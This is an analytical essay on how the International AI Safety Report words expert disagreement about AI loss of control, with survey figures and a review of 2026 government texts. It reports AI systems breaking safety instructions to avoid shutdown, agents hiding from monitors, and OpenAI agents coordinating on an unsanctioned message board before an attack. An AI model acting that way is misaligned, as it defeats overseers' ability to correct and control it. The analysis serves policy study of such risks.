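Experts disagree about how long the limits of AI systems will keep people in control of them. Each edition of the Report describes this disagreement in a sentence on how likely experts think a loss of control is. The wording of that sentence has changed twice, and no edition gives a probability.

### The sentence in three editions

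The interim edition of May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, sorts experts into three groups. Some find loss of control implausible, others find it likely, and the rest see "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity". The 2025 edition keeps the three groups but changes "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". The 2026 edition reduces the groups to two: experts who consider such scenarios implausible, and experts who find them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity".

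| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | Implausible; likely; low likelihood but severe | Implausible; likely; modest likelihood but severe | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention, given the severity |
| Period | None | The next several years (in the body of the chapter) | None |
| Reasons for the disagreement | Different expectations of AI progress and of society's response; no agreed method | Mixed evidence that is hard to interpret and extrapolate | Different views of future capabilities, propensities and deployment |
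| Systems of the day | Broad agreement among experts that they pose no significant risk | Experts agree that they pose no meaningful risk of active loss of control | The writers find that they lack the capabilities |

Nothing in the 2025 edition shows that the change from "low" to "modest" reflects any expert becoming more concerned. The Report cites nobody for the sentence, and neither adjective comes with a number, so an expert who put the chance at 5% could have accepted either word.

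The 2026 change matters more because an expert who puts the chance of losing control at 2% can now be in the same group as one who puts it at 80%, and readers no longer learn that some experts think loss of control is more likely than not. The grouping also depends partly on whether an expert thinks the risk deserves attention, so someone who thinks loss of control is possible but wants governments to focus on cybercrime doesn't clearly fit either group.

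It is also hard to tell what "likely" means without a stated period. An expert who thinks there is a 1% chance of a loss of control in any given year would put the chance at about 5% over five years and about 40% over fifty. That expert could report a low or a substantial likelihood, depending on the period they had in mind.

The explanations for the disagreement changed too. In 2024 the Report attributed it partly to different expectations about what steps people will take to limit the risks of AI and how well those steps will work. Two experts might agree on every technical point and still disagree about the risk because only one of them expects governments to act in time. A minister who hears that loss of control is implausible therefore needs to know whether that judgement assumes governments will act to prevent it.

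The 2025 explanation of the disagreement was mainly about evidence. The 2026 explanation follows the three conditions for active loss of control, and it is the most useful of the three explanations because it suggests what might change an expert's mind. An expert who doubts that AI will ever be capable enough should pay attention to how long agents can work unaided. One who relies on deployment restrictions should care more about whether companies follow them.

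All three editions find that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but only the first two say that experts agree on this. The finding settles little about the future, because it is consistent both with the view that machines will never escape control and with the view that they will do so within five years.

### A range without a distribution

In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, 80 consider loss of control implausible, 10 consider it likely and 10 see a modest chance of a severe outcome. In a second group of 100, 10 consider it implausible, 80 consider it likely and 10 see a modest chance of a severe outcome. The sentence in the 2025 Report is true of both groups, because it requires only that some experts hold each view. Assigning a hypothetical probability to each view would show how much the groups differ.

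| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible (0.1%) | 80 experts | 10 experts |
| Likely (70%) | 10 experts | 80 experts |
| Modest likelihood (5%) | 10 experts | 10 experts |
| Median estimate | 0.1% | 70% |
| Mean estimate | 7.6% | 56.5% |

A government advised by the second group would presumably treat loss of control as an emergency. One advised by the first might fund some research and turn to other problems, although the ten experts who disagree most alone raise the mean to 7.6%. The 2026 wording has the same gap, since it would fit either an 80–20 or a 10–90 split among experts.

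The formula gives the range of expert opinion, which shows that specialists have not settled the question, but it does not give the distribution. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure the distribution long before the Report's first edition. They sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people worried about superintelligent AI, others dismissed it as science fiction, and nobody knew how common either view was.

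### Whom the 2026 edition cites

The 2024 and 2025 editions give no references for their sentences on the likelihood of loss of control. In the 2026 chapter, Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and four for the view that they are implausible.

| Cited for "plausible" | Cited for "implausible" |
|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others (2024), on managing extreme AI risks | Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), a critique of AI hype |
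| Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), on what could cause human extinction | Jecker and others (2024), on AI and "the falling sky" |
| Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), a RAND report on extinction risk from AI | Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), a survey of scepticism about AI risk |
| Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), on human extinction and AI | Swoboda, Uuk and others (2026), an analysis of popular arguments against existential risk from AI |
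| Critch and Russell (2023), a taxonomy of risks to society | |
| Dung (2024), an argument that AI could soon disempower humanity | |

These works are reasonable sources for what sceptics argue, but weak evidence that their authors find catastrophe implausible. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy survey sceptics' arguments, yet Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Swoboda and co-authors likewise examine arguments against existential risk, which does not mean they accept them.

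Several of the cited authors also worked on the edition. Bengio chaired it, and Hinton, Yao and Russell were senior advisers. On the other side, Carina Prunkl, one of the edition's two lead writers, co-wrote the analysis by Swoboda and others. Some overlap is hard to avoid when so many experts contribute to a report on a small field, but it means the cited authors are not a sample of outside opinion.

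The references also concern only extinction and similar catastrophes, whereas the likelihood sentence covers loss of control, which the Report defines to include milder outcomes. An expert might expect people to lose control of some AI systems and still think extinction implausible.

The best argument for worrying about loss of control holds even if it is improbable. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an improbable event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. They add that several large companies intend to build AI with broadly human abilities, and that if the companies succeed, some scenarios that endanger humanity's whole future are hard to dismiss. To reject this argument, a sceptic has to show that the probability is extremely small, not just below one half.

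Bengio and colleagues summarise two main replies from sceptics. The first is that AI systems will never develop the capabilities needed for loss of control. This is a strong claim about all future technology, and the progress of AI agents since 2024 has made it harder to defend. The second is that people will monitor AI systems and stop dangerous behaviour. This reply is more persuasive because it does not depend on a permanent limit to what AI can do.

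The monitoring argument is appealing because an escape that takes many steps gives supervisors many chances to notice it. If an escape takes ten steps and supervisors have an independent 30% chance of noticing each one, the system would get through all ten unnoticed less than 3% of the time. The chances may not be independent, however. A system that can tell when someone is watching may avoid the watched steps, and a flaw in the monitoring could hide every step at once. OpenAI's agents used their unsanctioned message board for days in July 2026, although people eventually found out.

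### What surveys have found

Bengio and colleagues cite two surveys as evidence that experts disagree, but give no figures from either in the chapter. The larger is Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered a usable version of this wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

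A mean so far above the median indicates that many people gave low answers and a smaller number gave very high ones. For example, ten answers of 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70% would have almost the same mean and median. At most about a third of respondents can have thought catastrophe at least as likely as not. If more had answered 50% or higher, the mean would have been above 16.2% even if everyone else had answered zero.

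Grace and colleagues also used two other wordings. One limited the question to the next 100 years, and the other was specifically about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. The control wording comes closest to the subject of the Report's chapter, but it too covers only extinction or permanent disempowerment, so it excludes a loss of control that people could eventually reverse with great difficulty.

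AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports a response rate of 15% in its *FAQ*. It says it worked hard to limit the bias that arises when some kinds of people are more willing to reply than others. It compares its method favourably with that of a larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but its own survey did have a higher response rate. Even so, 85% of the researchers it approached did not take part, and their views could be quite different.

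The other survey that the 2026 edition cites, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the results as dividing experts into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and considers catastrophe improbable, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and considers catastrophe much more probable.

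Field's two camps resemble the two groups in the 2026 edition, and they suggest that some experts disagree because they have read different things. But people who already take the danger seriously are more likely to study it, and a sceptic may have met the main ideas and found them too unconvincing to pursue, so more reading might not make the sceptics worry.

More recent figures depend heavily on who answers. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

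Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave much lower estimates. In March 2026 their mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their question was narrower than the one the researchers answered, because it didn't cover people surviving but being permanently disempowered.

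Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when a survey asked them an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. A larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. This is compatible with the 2023 results, since a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may well worry more about disinformation or surveillance.

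| Source | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023; 15% response rate | Chance that AI advances cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Self-selected audience at Harvard | Adapted from the 2023 survey | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | Chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
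| Responsible AI UK | AI researchers | What worries you most about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

Researchers still use the 2023 survey for comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question and compared their answers with the human researchers' answers. Nearly all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Their agreement adds little evidence about the risk, because language models are trained on overlapping collections of human writing, so their answers are not independent.

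Individual estimates vary even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, at below 0.01%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, at 70%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a range of 10 to 25%, but this combines misuse with loss of control, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as including harm that people, organisations and states might do with AI. Axios points out that people also mean different things by "doom". Some mean literal extinction, while others include a loss of human control over society.

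### Words with fixed probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, avoids some of this vagueness by giving its probability terms fixed meanings. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The panel separately states its confidence in a finding, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence.

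On that scale, "likely" means a probability of at least two in three. Some of the experts who called loss of control "likely" in the 2024 and 2025 sentences may have meant that, and others only that it was more probable than not. The scale has no equivalent for "implausible" or "modest-likelihood".

Fixed definitions would make the sentence clearer but would not suit the subject perfectly. The median answer in the 2023 survey, 5%, would count as "very unlikely", and a minister might then disregard the risk. The difference between 0.01% and 5% is important for a possible catastrophe, and it is clearer from the numbers than from the label. The IPCC's scale also works best for judgements a group of authors can make jointly. The Report's writers have no joint estimate of how likely a loss of control is, so they would have to report several estimates or say that the evidence does not support an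 estimate.

Bengio and colleagues do report several estimates elsewhere. The chapter on future capabilities describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave the probability that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. These figures show how far the two groups disagree. The same method could produce estimates for loss of control, but forecasters would first need a precise definition of the event and a time period.

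### Disagreement about misuse

On misuse, the Report usually describes uncertainty in the evidence and says less about disagreement among experts. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues write that whether AI will help attackers or defenders more "remains uncertain". The chapter on cyberattacks explains that the same ability to find a software flaw helps a criminal exploit it and a company repair it, and that the result depends partly on who has access to the best models and how quickly defenders can adopt them. Neither passage describes experts as divided on the question.

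In the same chapter, the writers consider it "very likely" that AI contributed to the recent increase in phishing and deepfakes, because AI is clearly capable of both and several sources report real cases. They call its contribution to influence operations "likely". Unlike the IPCC, they do not attach percentages to these words, but they give their reasons, and the claims concern events that have already happened.

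The difference seems to come much more from the amount of evidence than from the kind of risk. In 2024, when there were few studies of biological misuse, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* recorded that experts disagreed about how much AI could help with practical laboratory work. By 2026 there were test results, and the corresponding chapter discussed what those results could and could not show.

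The 2026 edition also records disagreement about tampering, which means secretly interfering with an AI system's development so that it serves someone's hidden purpose. This is plainly misuse. Nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice, and Bengio and colleagues again report that some researchers expect hidden objectives that are hard to detect, while others expect security measures to be sufficient.

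In its chapter on jobs, the interim edition calls scenarios in which AI dramatically reduces the demand for labour "relatively fringe" among economists. It does not say how common either view is in the dispute over loss of control. The writers may have thought that neither side was fringe, or they may have lacked the evidence to say.

### Objections to the formula

The Report attributes each view to "some" experts, which risks false balance by making a rare opinion look as common as a widespread one. The surveys suggest that this is not a serious problem for the 2026 version, which describes only two groups. Half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or less, and at least 41.2% put it above 10% under every wording of the question, so neither low estimates nor considerable concern was rare. The risk is greater in the earlier versions, which put experts who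 considered loss of control "likely" in a separate group without indicating its size.

Readers of the first two editions also could not check who the experts were. The 2026 edition improves on this by giving ten references, although two of the four on the sceptical side do not show what their authors believe. The six-to-four split between the references does not establish how many experts hold each view.

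Critics could also object to the sentence's practical effect, because a government that prefers to wait can quote "experts disagree" as a reason. The earlier *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* already tried to prevent this reading by warning that preparation might take many years. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that Bengio also co-wrote, repeats that experts have reached no consensus and treats this as a reason to develop better methods of assessing the risk.

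A sceptic, by contrast, can object that the phrase about high severity lets people win every argument by speculating. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, and anyone who accepts that calculation will consider the risk important at almost any probability. The objection is fair when the probability is only a guess.

The interim edition anticipated part of this criticism. It notes that there was little research on how likely a loss of control is, and that expert opinion can offer some guidance in the meantime but "cannot replace research". The 2023 survey came with a similar caution. People who are very good at building AI systems are not necessarily good at predicting how those systems will affect society in thirty years, and Gizmodo quotes the survey's researchers as warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide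 to objective truth", although experts are well placed to make educated guesses.

This is a good reason not to treat a survey median as a measurement of the risk, but a weaker reason to leave the median out, because the sentence on likelihood is also a report of opinion, and a less precise one. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues could have added a sentence saying that the median answer in the largest survey they cite was 5%, that many answers were far higher, and that the question was about extinction or permanent disempowerment. They might have had good reasons not to, since the survey was over two years old and most of the researchers approached had not replied.

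Better research would make such counts of opinion less important. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes trying to estimate the probability that each of the most promising strategies for controlling AI would succeed. Experts would probably still disagree about the results, but they would be disagreeing about how reliable a particular safeguard is, which other researchers could test.

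## Government texts after Paris: New Delhi, the United Nations and the UK proposal

Loss of control returned to official documents after the Paris summit, though the next summit contributed little to this. Governments met in New Delhi in February 2026 and agreed on a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. In July, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a growing risk, and in November the British prime minister proposed an international agreement to keep people in control of AI.

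### The New Delhi Declaration

The declaration has seven headings, which the Indian hosts called pillars or "Chakras". According to Greater Kashmir, they cover wider access to AI resources, economic growth and the social good, the use of AI in science, social empowerment, people's skills, efficient and resilient systems, and "secure and trusted AI". The principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. According to the preamble, which appears in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

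None of the headings names misuse, loss of control or human oversight. The nearest is "secure and trusted AI", which could refer to protecting a model from hackers, keeping it away from criminals, or stopping it from evading human oversight. The Indian portal Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* summarises the text as stressing international cooperation, national sovereignty and trustworthy frameworks. The headings don't show everything the text says, but ministers at Seoul had given misuse and loss of control a paragraph each, and governments at New Delhi chose neither as one of the text's seven main subjects.

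The 2026 edition of the Report came out about a week before the declaration's text was nearly final, which left little time for it to influence the declaration. But governments with nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel had seen earlier drafts of the Report, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation.

The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). On 21 February, India's public broadcaster counted 88 endorsing countries and international organisations (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). A few days later, Global Government Forum reported 89 countries and the EU (*Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). Vikaspedia gives a total of 91. The list probably grew after the summit, as the Paris list had.

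The American signature on this text is easier to explain than the British one. Wording on multilateralism had reportedly deterred the United States at Paris, and voluntary principles that respect national sovereignty would have been less objectionable. Britain had complained that the Paris statement avoided "harder questions" about national security, and a pillar on secure AI may have partly addressed that complaint.

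*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described "a decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. "Theoretical" fairly described a full loss of control in February 2026, but not misuse, since criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks. According to NewsX, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called the summit a "grand success" and cited more than $250 billion in pledged infrastructure investment. Nolan put the figure at $200 billion. On either figure, the competition for investment that had shaped the Paris summit continued in New Delhi.

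### The UN Panel and its mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The panel reviews the evidence, and the dialogue is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss it.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Two members are from China and two from the United States, so American scientists take part even though their government declined to endorse the 2026 edition of the Report. The Panel must record where scientists agree and disagree, and it may not prescribe policy. The resolution limits it to non-military uses of AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and any military use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. Its remit lasts three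 years, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) contains the Panel's first findings. They represent a "broad consensus" of the members, but no member has to endorse every point.

### What the Panel found

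The Panel calls AI agents a "step change" for governance. It writes that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act.

One problem is that supervisors have no reliable way to tell when a model is hiding its abilities or intentions. In laboratories, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel concludes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents failing to do so are accumulating.

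The other reason is that AI now helps to build AI. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents do better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but they succeed less often on eight-hour tasks. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress, which would leave people less time to learn how to control each new system before a more capable one replaces it.

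These passages are blunter than the corresponding chapter of the 2026 edition of the Report. The Panel does not define loss of control or say that experts disagree about how likely it is. It also omits the Report's finding that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for it. A minister who read only the UN document would probably be more worried than one who read only the Report.

However, the two documents are not independent. Bengio leads the work on both, and the Panel repeatedly cites the 2026 edition, including for the evidence dilemma. The UN document is therefore better evidence that concern about loss of control has spread to a wider and more international group of scientists than it is evidence that new research has confirmed the danger. Tanner and colleagues also list a critique by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others, who argued that the preliminary report did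 not establish the Panel's independence.

The Panel's most concrete evidence on misuse concerns cyberattacks. It describes tests in which Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. These uses were defensive, but attackers can use the same ability to find flaws to exploit.

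The Panel's list of evidence gaps includes biological and chemical attacks. The Panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise such attacks require, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". Loss of control is not on the list, which is odd because the Report had found much thinner evidence for it than for biological misuse. But the Panel presents the list only as examples, so the omission does not mean that it considers the science of loss of control settled.

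The Panel also points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and retrain it for malicious purposes, and the developer can no longer withdraw it. This problem concerns misuse more than loss of control. Companies that keep their weights private can do more to prevent misuse, but the Panel judges even their current efforts insufficient.

### Human oversight at the Global Dialogue

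Governments received these findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first session of the Global Dialogue. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. At the launch of the Panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). On the Dialogue's second day, OpenAI's agents began using the message board from which their attack on Hugging Face developed, although the public did not yet know this.

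The United Nations programme placed "robust human oversight" under human rights, with transparency and accountability, and had a separate theme for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This suggests that the concern was mainly with decisions about individuals, rather than with systems that escape control. For example, an official should be able to check an AI system's rejection of a welfare claim and answer for it. IT-Online quoted Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs, as asking more broadly for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight".

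Neither phrase appears in the main conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs observed emerging convergence: AI's promise and wider implications, unequal access to computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of these areas is about misuse or human control, although protecting children would cover some misuse, such as AI-generated abuse images.

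Consultations before the meeting help to explain this. According to Tanner and colleagues, they drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Many governments have few people who can test an advanced model and little computing power of their own, so access to the technology may well seem more urgent to them than a danger that arises in a handful of foreign companies.

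*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, reached a similar conclusion from the participants' statements. It found that access to AI was the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Many participants called for some coordination of rules, but they said little about where governments might work to stop AI from threatening peace or security.

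The UN has scheduled the second Dialogue for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any later sessions.

### A research agenda from Singapore

Researchers have described the work of keeping control of AI in more detail than governments have. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) grew out of a scientific conference in Singapore. Bengio and other researchers wrote it, and governments did not negotiate its wording or sign it. The "consensus" is agreement among the participating scientists about what to study.

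The research agenda divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and control, meaning monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong. Assessing the risk of loss of control belongs to the first group and includes the proposal to estimate how likely the leading control strategies are to succeed. The agenda does not commit anyone to fund or carry out this work, but it shows what research a government would have to pay for to turn a promise of human control into something testers could check.

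### The proposed Manchester Compact

In September 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he made human control the centre of this plan, telling a parliamentary committee that nations should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails.

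| Guardrail | Risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Misalignment and loss of control |
| Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly | Both misuse and loss of control |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Both misuse and loss of control |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Misuse |

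Burnham's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. He warned of a "tipping point" beyond which AI might improve in ways that people could neither fully understand nor be sure of controlling. This scenario combines passive and active loss of control, because companies would choose to hand their research over to AI and the resulting systems might then resist correction.

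He had taken advice from the AI Security Institute, whose leaders wrote to him on 29 November. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they told him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. Companies were already automating much of their research. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares.

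The letter supports Burnham's concern but complicates his first guardrail. If nobody can ensure that a model does what people want, no advanced model can strictly meet that condition today. Governments could respond by banning the most capable systems until someone finds a method, or by accepting some level of risk. Accepting some risk would take them back to the thresholds that ministers at Seoul promised to work on but never agreed. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and these may show which option Britain prefers.

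Burnham's practical measures at home deal mostly with misuse. He spoke days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered reviews of the government's cyber defences and promised to pass a bill requiring operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has budgeted £500 million to test frontier AI and defend against attacks, on top of an earlier £200 million. There is no comparable bill on loss of control. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

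This order has a drawback, because a national law could bind companies that operate in Britain without waiting for other governments, while the compact depends on states with very different aims. Barker (2026) raises the question of Burnham's influence in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* One thing Burnham can do is offer expertise. He has opened the AI Security Institute's services to other countries, and many of those that asked for capacity-building in Geneva have no such institute.

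Other governments' positions earlier in 2026 suggest that agreement will be hard. In June, a US executive order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and ruled out compulsory licensing. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring a "pro-growth approach" to AI. China was building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had agreed to establish by July. Tanner and colleagues describe all three developments and see a widening divide between the United States and China.

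The second and third guardrails might fit the American scheme if they remained voluntary. The first would be harder to accept for any government that thinks a rival would ignore it. However, the principle is not new to either power, since both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns about "issues of control".

### Whether "human control" means the same thing

Burnham's proposal and the UN Panel's report clearly return to loss of control, which governments left out at Paris, but the New Delhi pillars and the Global Dialogue's conclusions do not. The texts also use similar words for different things.

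| Text | Wording | What it concerns | Relation to loss of control in the Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | "Secure and trusted AI" | The heading does not specify | Unclear |
| UN Panel | "Loss of control" | Agents that evade supervision or violate instructions | Close to the active kind, but without a definition |
| Global Dialogue | "Robust human oversight" | Responsibility for what AI systems do, in line with international law | Overlaps with the passive kind |
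| Singapore Consensus | "Control" | Monitoring systems after release and intervening | A means of preventing it |
| UK proposal | "Humans must always retain control" | Noticing faults and stepping in | Covers both kinds, and lesser failures too |

The meaning of "control" can shift even within one document. The Panel warns that countries relying on foreign models may lose "practical control" over standards and safeguards, and it describes openly published models as "difficult to control" because their developers cannot withdraw them. In the first case another country's companies have control, and in the second anyone who downloads the model does. The Report uses "loss of control" to mean that nobody has control, which is not true of either case. Burnham's statement that elected governments must shape AI's future is also about who should be in charge. A government could sign a text on "human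 control" with any of these meanings in mind.

It also takes a much smaller failure to breach the British principle than to meet the Report's definition of loss of control. The July attack by OpenAI's agents fell short of that definition, but it would plainly breach a rule that people must always retain control. One advantage of the stricter rule is that governments would have to respond to small failures while they could still correct them. But companies already report such failures in their own tests, and if the G20 adopts the principle without saying which failures count, each signatory will be able to decide for itself whether anyone has broken it.
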